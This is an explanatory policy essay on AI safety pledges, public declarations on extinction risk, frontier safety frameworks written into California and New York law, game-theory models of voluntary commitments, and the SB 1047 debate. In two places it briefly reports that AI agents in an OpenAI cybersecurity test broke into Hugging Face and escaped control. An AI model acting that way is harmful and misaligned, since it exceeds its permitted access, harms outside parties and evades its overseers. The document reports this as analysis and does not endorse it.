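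That maximum is small for the largest companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A single fine would hardly affect its decision about a profitable model. Several violations would cost more. An official finding that a company had ignored its own safety rules might do more harm than the fine, since customers and courts would notice.

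The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons, but the company must follow whatever the current version requires. Because the attorney general can enforce that document, lawyers have a reason to keep ambitious promises out of it, and companies can put those promises in a second, voluntary document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its page about voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, lists both documents.

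Even when a developer has two documents, the law still covers some of what it says in the voluntary one. Senate Bill 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever the statements appear, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. California could act if Anthropic claimed in a voluntary risk report to have a safeguard that it didn't have. Anthropic probably wouldn't violate the law by merely missing one of the goals it describes as not being hard commitments.

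Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, the act follows the Californian model, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Two official actions in 2026

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Past safety pledges aren't the stated subject of these demands, but they could become relevant if the FTC compared the companies' safeguards with what they had told customers, as it normally would in a deception case. The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking a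 promise.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July incident in which AI agents in one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The accusation is about OpenAI's conduct and would be the same if the company had never signed a pledge.

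The pledges could still matter as evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous cyber capabilities. Even if OpenAI withdrew that promise, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger of this kind, because the promise shows that it knew about the risk. A court might also compare OpenAI's precautions with the industry's published frameworks.

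## How declarations shape which AI risks get attention

When well-known scientists and executives publicly name a danger in a declaration, it can become harder for officials to ignore, which leaves them less time for other dangers. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems, experts and remedies policymakers consider. Naming a danger in advance can also matter in court, where OpenAI's 2023 promise to test its models for dangerous cyber capabilities could count against it.

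People who issue declarations can set the agenda by naming a problem, raising the standing of particular experts, spreading a vocabulary, or offering a remedy that officials can copy.

### A warning in 2023 and a demand in 2025

The organisers of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI openly wanted to put the problem on the agenda. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the one-sentence statement was meant to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge. A minister who privately worries about extinction may say nothing for fear of looking foolish. Once hundreds of experts have signed, the minister can raise the subject more safely, knowing that colleagues have seen the same names. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, also mentions the "Overton window", the range of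 ideas people can discuss in politics without seeming extreme.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the one-sentence statement alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

The signers asked only that the risk be made a priority and didn't say what governments should do. But by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, they suggested what sort of problem it was. Governments handle those dangers through security agencies, scientific advisers and treaties, whereas they handle a biased hiring program through courts and labour inspectors. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, likewise called for as much effort on future AI as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

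European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI aloud in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses risk, notes that the question of extinction also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before the Bletchley summit that November. The statement's influence beyond direct quotation is harder to judge, because ChatGPT had come out only six months before it and governments would have discussed AI anyway.

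In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explains superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people had signed at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the total later passed 50,000.

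Hinton and Bengio signed both texts. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the first, but *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) does not list them among the prominent signers of the second. The business figures it lists, Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, don't run AI companies.

The obvious explanation is that a chief executive could sign the 2023 sentence without changing the company's work, whereas signing the 2025 one would have meant calling for a ban on what the company was trying to build. The three may still have been sincere in 2023, since someone can fear extinction and think that a ban would fail. The two lists of signatories show that these executives accept the problem but haven't publicly accepted the proposed ban.

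### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think the 2023 statement put the wrong problem on the agenda. They argue that public attention is limited, so focusing on the speculative risk of extinction draws it away from harms that are already happening, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They also argue that this shift benefits companies because, as an essay in Undark argues, drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with harms they cause now. Warning that a product might end the world can also flatter the company that makes it, by implying that the product is powerful.

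The journal *Nature* made the first two points in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* answers that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but it doesn't settle how much, or whether other harms get less as a result. The second step has also become weaker since 2023. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they caused present-day harm to a company by escaping control, which is what people who worry about extinction had warned about.

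In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first step on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance. They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second that May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

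Three groups of participants read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

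The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics are right, the same headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines when first tested | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
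| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these six results, the fall of 0.42, fits the critics' prediction. It just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third study. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% standard about three would look significant by chance if all of them were false. Only the rise of 0.18 remains clearly significant after the correction. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

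*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The participants were members of the public in an online panel, who read a few headlines once and answered straight away. They could also give every harm a high rating, because worrying more about one didn't require them to worry less about another. Legislators, however, have limited time. If a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and gives four to extinction, six remain for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as before. The experiments also didn't test the effect of warnings from the heads of AI companies, which is the part of the objection that most directly concerns declarations.

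The documents governments and companies have since agreed on are mixed evidence. The White House commitments came two months after the statement and included research on bias and privacy, so those subjects had not been dropped. At Seoul the companies repeated that promise, but the new procedure of thresholds and safeguards covered only severe risks. *Brainrot* (2026) treats the choice of which problems to deal with, and in what order, as triage. It argues that company-led initiatives have too much influence on that choice, and that addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it are overlooked.

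Innovation and economic growth may be bigger rivals for attention than extinction. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for signs of companies bending regulation to their own interests. They found 249 instances, most often accompanied by arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. The researchers don't claim to measure companies' influence, and news reports are an uneven sample of what companies do. Still, the later AI summits also turned towards adoption and growth, which took time from both kinds of risk.

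### Whether the signers believe what they sign

The third step of the objection is about the signers' motives. A simple reply is that they meant what they said. Nobody has good evidence about what each executive was thinking, but some facts support this reply.

Many signers had no AI company to promote. Fear of extinction was also fairly common among researchers before the statement. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding and long before he had a product to sell, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

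Meta did not sign, although it had as much to gain as its rivals if signing was free advertising. Its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed the risk, so the simplest explanation is that executives signed or declined according to their beliefs. But Meta was also giving away its model weights, and may have feared that talk of extinction would lead to restrictions on releasing them.

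Belief and self-interest can also coincide. An executive who sincerely fears extinction may still enjoy the attention, and may find it easier to keep believing in a danger that makes the company seem important. Whatever the motive, officials hear the same warning from the same people, so the effect on the agenda is the same.

### What policy experts say about industry influence

Experiments on the public can't show what happens in legislatures, so researchers have asked people who work closer to them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies try to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

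| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Influence through the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The experts described agenda-setting by companies, which included spreading arguments against regulation, steering discussion towards some problems and away from others, and setting default standards and measures of progress. Most feared that this would produce weak rules or none. This fear differs from the older worry that big companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors.

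These counts show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, but they don't measure how much it changes policy. Lobbying could matter more than agenda-setting even though fewer experts mentioned it. Wei and colleagues also showed the interviewees a list of channels before asking which were relevant, and people are more likely to agree with an item on a list than to think of it themselves. The sample included a current and a former congressional staffer, but most of the others worked in universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and nobody worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. People who compete with companies for officials' attention may overestimate how much of it the companies get.

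Most interviewees didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy, meaning turned it against the public interest. They would have found it hard to establish whether it had, because they named 14 different goals that regulation should serve. Wei and colleagues add that some industry involvement is desirable, since companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack.

Companies set agendas, and the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that campaign groups do too, by making some views of a problem respectable and pushing others aside. It expects this to work best on new technologies, which legislators know little about, and warns that industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules in their own favour. The Center for AI Safety could be an example of such a group, though in November 2026 it used a statement to attack a leading AI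 company.

### Who counts as an expert

A declaration also gives officials and journalists a list of people to consult. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories of its 2023 statement as "AI experts and public figures" and listed company executives beside independent scientists. A reader could easily conclude that they were all the same kind of expert, although only some had money at stake.

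Journalists already quoted industry more often than civil society. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 media articles in which nobody from civil society was among the 25 people and organisations quoted most often. They also cite a study of the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Journalists tended to call the company representatives "experts" and those from civil society "sceptics". These figures cover the press, not government. Some of the imbalance is fair, because company staff know things about unreleased models that nobody else does, but that knowledge doesn't make them authorities on how much risk the public should accept.

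The 2025 call partly challenged this idea of expertise. The Future of Life Institute gathered scientists, religious leaders, actors, and politicians from the left and right. The call required public support as well as a scientific consensus before the ban could be lifted. An official who accepted that condition would have to consult many people who know nothing about machine learning.

### "Frontier AI" and "Super Intelligence"

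Vocabulary affects the agenda because rules apply to whatever their terms cover. The British and South Korean governments put "frontier AI" in the title of the Seoul commitments, and Californian law now places duties on "frontier developers". The term is useful because the most capable models may pose new dangers. But it leaves out older or specialised systems that are already doing harm, such as a simple program that wrongly denies people welfare benefits. It also flatters developers by suggesting that they are pioneers.

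The American government has since tried to change the name of the field. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026), Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" since July 2025. He polled users of his social network on alternatives ten days before the order and announced his choice to the United Nations on 22 September.

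The executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" without changing existing law. The new term covers exactly what federal law already called artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

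The federal definition of Super Intelligence conflicts with how the term was already used in the debate about AI risk. The signers of the 2025 call wanted to prohibit superintelligence in the sense of machines far more capable than people, but the federal definition also covers a program that forecasts tomorrow's weather. Someone who knows only the official meaning could think the signers want to ban weather forecasts, and a campaigner who says that superintelligence doesn't exist yet will seem to contradict the government.

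Nothing suggests that Trump intended this. He said that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and the order refers to its "limitless opportunities". Talking Points Memo's opinion piece *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) argues that he has nonetheless entered a debate about whether such machines would bring utopia or disaster. The new name could even increase alarm. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thinks "super" sounds more worrying than "artificial" and calls the new name a poor choice, according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

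The order doesn't bind companies, but several followed the government's choice of term. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with investors. Trump had threatened to treat people who refused as "the enemy", and an industry lobbyist told AFP that the choice of term "isn't a fight you need to pick".

Trump's rebranding of AI as "superintelligence" has had only partial success. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that by early December, agencies were using both terms, sometimes on the same web page. Governor Gavin Newsom had told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near the level that "superintelligence" used to imply.

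### How a company policy became a legal template

Officials who accept that a problem is urgent still need something to do about it, so whoever already has a remedy has an advantage. The frontier safety framework is the best example in AI. It began as Anthropic's own policy in September 2023 and became an international pledge at Seoul eight months later. Twelve companies already had frameworks when California's legislators made them compulsory for large developers in 2025, and New York then did the same.

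Legislators had good reasons to copy the idea of frameworks. They didn't have to invent a system for a technology that few of them understood, and companies that already had frameworks could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. Some of the people behind the frameworks had hoped from the start that legislators would copy them.

The penalties grew at each stage, from criticism to fines, but companies still decide where the danger thresholds lie, as they did under the original commitments. Legislators could have told a regulator to set the thresholds, or required companies to get a licence before training a very powerful model. But officials had a dozen working examples of the company-set approach to download and adapt, and no comparable set for either alternative.

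California's law also kept the template's focus on catastrophes. It requires frameworks only for large-scale harm from a single incident. A chatbot that made thousands of teenagers a little more isolated would fall outside that requirement, because the harm would build up gradually. California could still deal with such harms in other laws, but anyone who wants those laws has to start without a template.

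It is hard to know what legislators would have done if companies had never written frameworks. They might have passed a stricter law with their own thresholds, or no law at all.

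## Whether voluntary pledges forestall legislation

California's legislators turned a voluntary company policy into law, but voluntary policies can also forestall legislation. When companies act, or seem to act, before legislators do, people may see less need for a law. Economists often call this "pre-empting" a law, though in American politics the word usually means that a federal law overrides state laws.

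### Doing just enough to stop a campaign

People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby for it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built a model based on the money and effort this takes. They compare consumers who campaign for a law to a newcomer entering a market. An established company usually keeps newcomers out by making the market less profitable for them, but firms in this model keep consumers out of politics by giving them part of what they want.

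Suppose a law would prevent 100 units of harm, and the campaign to pass it would cost 60. If firms do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile and society gains 40. If firms voluntarily prevent 40 units of harm, the law would prevent only the other 60, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the campaign does not go ahead. Society still gains 40. Voluntary action looks better once the firms' own costs are included. If firms paid 0.3 for each unit of harm prevented, society would gain 10 from the law and 28 from the voluntary action.

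But suppose people believe that a pledge will prevent 40 units of harm when it will really prevent 5. Campaigners act on that belief and still stop, so society gains 5 units when it could have gained 40. Forestalling a law does harm here because outsiders can't verify the pledge. If campaigners knew its true value, they would see that a law could prevent another 95 units, and they would carry on.

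Campaigners can avoid this without identifying every false pledge. If they know that half of pledges deliver 40 and half deliver 5, they will expect 22.5 on average, which leaves 77.5 to gain from a law, so they keep campaigning. They can also start again once they discover that a pledge has failed. But if the pledge concerns a rare AI catastrophe, they might not find out for years, or until the catastrophe happens.

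Firms do more to reduce harm voluntarily when the threat of a law is greater. Suppose an industry causes 100 units of harm, which a law would end. If campaigning for the law cost the equivalent of 30 units, firms would have to prevent 70 units themselves to stop the campaign. If it cost more than 100, nobody would campaign and firms wouldn't need to do anything. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Using conservation group membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, they found that firms cut their releases when membership grew. By the same reasoning, AI companies can offer less when a legislature is deadlocked, because a campaign that will probably fail is worth less to the people running it.

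Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models a firm that activists can boycott. If there is no regulator, being able to regulate itself hurts the firm, because activists will boycott it until it does. When there is a regulator, the firm benefits from being able to regulate itself, because it can act first and prevent a public rule.

### How people respond to voluntary action

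*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on whether firms' voluntary environmental programmes reduce demand for laws. Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which suggests that a joint code could forestall a law more effectively than one company's policy.

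Later experiments found much smaller effects on the public. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. The pledges improved their opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but did not significantly change their support for a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges also did not make participants more likely to adopt the company's position on the bill.

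For the second experiment, the researchers chose a group of insecticides that harm bees, a less familiar subject on which people might change their minds more easily. Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts supported regulation slightly more than those who didn't, by about 3 points out of 100.

The small overall effect may be the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, and people who thought so wanted less regulation. But participants who read about them also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules, and people who thought that wanted more regulation.

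Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of action by a whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether the experiment had worked as intended, they found a marginally significant drop of less than 2 points in support for regulation. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), a Swiss study that used a national referendum, reached the opposite conclusion.

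The evidence on the public is mixed, and any effect is probably small. Officials and activists may matter more for AI laws, since few voters follow the details of a technical bill. Kim and colleagues didn't study either group, but they point out that voluntary action might still give firms more credibility when they lobby regulators directly.

A pledge can't forestall a law unless people believe it, and many Americans are suspicious of AI companies. In a 2026 poll reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said the rules AI companies propose for their own industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies. Only 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. The question was about proposed regulations, but people may well view pledges the same way.

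*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people prefer governments to private bodies as the authority over AI, whatever the AI is used for. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology firms was not significantly related to support. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a pledge would reduce support for a law mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, and that making the company seem more trustworthy would have little effect.

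### Voluntary commitments in a simulated race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that voluntary commitments can sometimes work better than a law, in which case forestalling the law would do no harm. In their model, two developers race for a large prize, and each can work safely or unsafely. Safe work is slower and more expensive. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

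Suppose the prize is worth 100 per round to a developer working at the safe speed, and unsafe work carries a 60% risk of disaster. Ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so their shares are worth 75 each per round, but they keep them only 40% of the time and average 30. If only one developer is unsafe, that developer always wins and averages 60, while the safe one gets nothing. Each developer is therefore better off working unsafely whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both worked safely.

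The outcome depends on the risk. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers average 60 each, so both gain from taking it. At 90%, an unsafe developer averages only 15 against a safe rival, and safe work spreads without any rules. If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, developers face a dilemma when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, that range is 33% to 78%.

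A regulator who punished all unsafe work would help in this middle range, but below it would discourage risks that benefit both developers. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safe work. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it can be punished. There are five strategies:

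| Strategy | Offers to commit? | How the developer behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safe committer | Yes | Works safely if the rival also commits, otherwise unsafely; never punishes |
| Enforcer | Yes | Does the same, but punishes a rival that breaks the commitment |
| Cheat | Yes | Always works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always works unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always works safely |

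The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. A developer with payoff *f*<sub>A</sub> copies one with payoff *f*<sub>B</sub> with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−β(*f*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>)</sup>),

where β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 50%. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculated how much of the time each strategy prevails.

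Open risk-takers prevail when the risk is low, enforcers when it is moderate, and independent safe developers when it is high. Punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. Enforcers also slow themselves down when they punish, and if they lose too much speed, some cheats survive.

The voluntary scheme works better than blanket punishment in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, blanket punishment suppresses useful risk-taking, while the voluntary scheme spares developers who take risks openly. When the risk is moderate and punishers lose a lot by punishing, blanket punishment leaves a lot of unsafe work. The voluntary scheme leaves less because enforcers work safely only when their rivals commit, so a developer gains nothing by refusing to commit. The results are similar when an outside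 institution does the punishing, although milder penalties work less well at moderate risk.

The model by Han and colleagues is weak support for existing AI pledges. Developers in the model can stay out of an agreement, but those who join are penalised for cheating. Han and colleagues call these agreements binding and suggest that companies could enforce them through legal contracts. The Seoul commitments have no such penalty. They also apply whether or not rivals sign, so a company can stay out and take advantage of the signatories' caution.

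The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk, not the public. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers together earn 20 units more than two safe ones. If their unsafe work caused more than 20 units of expected harm to everyone else, society would be better off with safe development, and punishing them wouldn't be over-regulation. The case for letting developers opt out is therefore much weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary commercial ones.

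### Later models of AI competition

More recent models also suggest that voluntary safety depends on enforcement and good information. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), where users deal with the same developer repeatedly and decide how often to check its system, weak enforcement lets unsafe developers survive or even dominate. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that regulation works only if users' trust in developers depends on how effective the regulators are. It adds journalists and other commentators, who can investigate and tell users what they find. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), cautions that most models of this kind assume a winner-takes-all race, whereas real developers can also cooperate, for example by testing one another's AI systems.

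*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs competing to be first through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's prospects. Each lab gets the full commercial advantage of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds. In the main example, racing labs take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

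Labs wouldn't keep a voluntary pledge to go at the slower pace. Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much it reduces the accumulated hazard. At the slower pace, another month's delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, but a competing lab would accept the delay only if it reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 points. Every lab would therefore speed up again.

Even binding safety measures may achieve less than people expect. If safety research produced 25% more knowledge and labs kept working at the same speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by racing faster, so it would fall only to 66%. A company could therefore keep a promise to do more safety work and still provide less protection than the public had counted on when it stopped asking for a law.

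These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the model reproduced the assumed speed. More generally, companies can want a slower race and be unable to achieve it through pledges. In Gan's example, the labs' expected payoff would be more than three times as high under the common rule, so they would have a selfish reason to support a law.

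### How pledges could prepare the way for law

The rival hypothesis is that pledges help bring about legislation. They could do this by proving that a measure is feasible, giving legislators a text to copy, as frontier safety frameworks did in California, and giving companies a reason to want their competitors bound by the same rules.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary action makes people more willing to support a law. In two studies reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when companies announce that they are adopting a politically contested practice, such as using cage-free eggs, public support for making it compulsory can increase, although the effect depends on people's politics. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that people expected less opposition from Walmart. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators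 could mention companies' endorsements when they explain a law to the public.

A company that keeps its pledge may also want a law, because the law would raise its rivals' costs. Suppose one company spends 10 on safety tests and its competitor spends 2. A law requiring both to spend 10 would cost the first company nothing and its competitor 8. Raising the requirement to 30 would cost each of them a further 20 and give the first company no further advantage. It therefore has a reason to support a law that matches its own practice, but not a stricter one. Dana and Nadler also cite research suggesting that regulators may demand more from firms that have shown they can do more, which could discourage ambitious pledges.

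Companies that depend on one another can benefit from a safety law too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the two share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. Without a law, each adds 1 unit and earns 3. If a law made each add 2 units, each would earn 4 and the product would be twice as safe. Neither would add the second unit on its own, because it would pay the whole cost of that unit and get only half the revenue.

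A badly designed law can make the product less safe in the same model. If the law required only the specialist to make sure the product had 1.8 units of safety, the builder would leave all the work to the specialist, and the product's safety would fall from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues' result shows that companies can sincerely ask for regulation out of self-interest. It doesn't show that rival labs would welcome a law, because the companies in the model are business partners.

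### Evidence that would separate the two hypotheses

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about companies and officials:

| What to observe | If pledges forestall laws | If pledges prepare the way for laws |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' response to a bill that would enforce their own pledges | They oppose it | They support or accept it |
| Companies' conduct when the threat of a law recedes | They weaken or drop their pledges | They keep their pledges |
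| How officials use pledges in debates | As a reason to wait | As proof that a legal duty is workable |
| Timing of laws on subjects with pledges, compared with similar subjects without them | Later | Sooner |

A law that follows a pledge doesn't show that the pledge failed to delay it. Companies have most reason to make pledges on subjects where they already expect a law, so laws would often follow pledges even if every pledge had caused a delay. A company's public support for a bill can also mislead, since the company risks little by supporting a bill that is sure to fail, or a weak one that might replace a stricter one.

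Evidence that people want a law after a company breaks its pledge wouldn't show whether pledges forestall legislation or lead to it. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, campaigners resume their efforts once they learn that voluntary action has achieved little. Supporters of the stepping-stone hypothesis would also expect a broken pledge to strengthen the case for turning it into law.

Both hypotheses could be right about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for much stricter rules, and the example of the two companies' testing budgets shows why a company might welcome a modest law. Researchers could test this by having half of a group of legislative staff read about the Seoul commitments, then asking the whole group to rate two bills. One bill would require companies to follow their own safety frameworks, and the other would let a regulator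 set the danger thresholds. If the staff who had read about the commitments were more likely to support the first bill and less likely to support the second, the pledges would be helping a modest law to pass while forestalling a strict one.

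## How AI pledges have been used in debates over laws

Nobody has run that experiment on legislative staff, but politicians and companies have argued about several real bills since the first AI pledges. Some cited the pledges as a reason to pass a law, and others as a reason not to.

### California's SB 1047 in 2024

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year from 2026, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. The state senate first passed the bill, by 32 votes to 1, on 21 May 2024, the same day sixteen organisations agreed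 to the Seoul commitments.

Wiener argued that the large developers had already promised to do the most important part of what the bill required. When OpenAI opposed it in August, he replied that it "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. This was awkward for opponents, because a company that objects to compulsory testing has to explain what is wrong with requiring what it says it already does. Schimmelfennig's reluctant governments were constrained by their own earlier statements in much the same way.

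The argument worked well for testing but less well for the rest of the bill. Suppose a developer tests a model, concludes that the risk of a disaster is tiny, and releases it. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer's own judgement is final. Under SB 1047, if a disaster then happened, the attorney general could have asked a court to find that a careful developer would have held the model back. The bill would therefore have increased the legal risk from honest mistakes as well as from broken promises, so a company could oppose the bill while fully intending to keep its pledge.

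OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in favour of "a federally-driven set of AI policies, rather than a patchwork of state laws". On 29 August, the day after the bill passed the state assembly, the US AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models before release. Sam Altman wrote on X that it was "important that this happens at the national level". Unlike the bill's requirements, the testing agreement was voluntary.

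Among the other signatories of the Seoul commitments, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk of xAI supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". SB 1047 is a poor test of whether pledges hinder or help the passage of laws, because it contained many requirements that the companies had never promised to meet.

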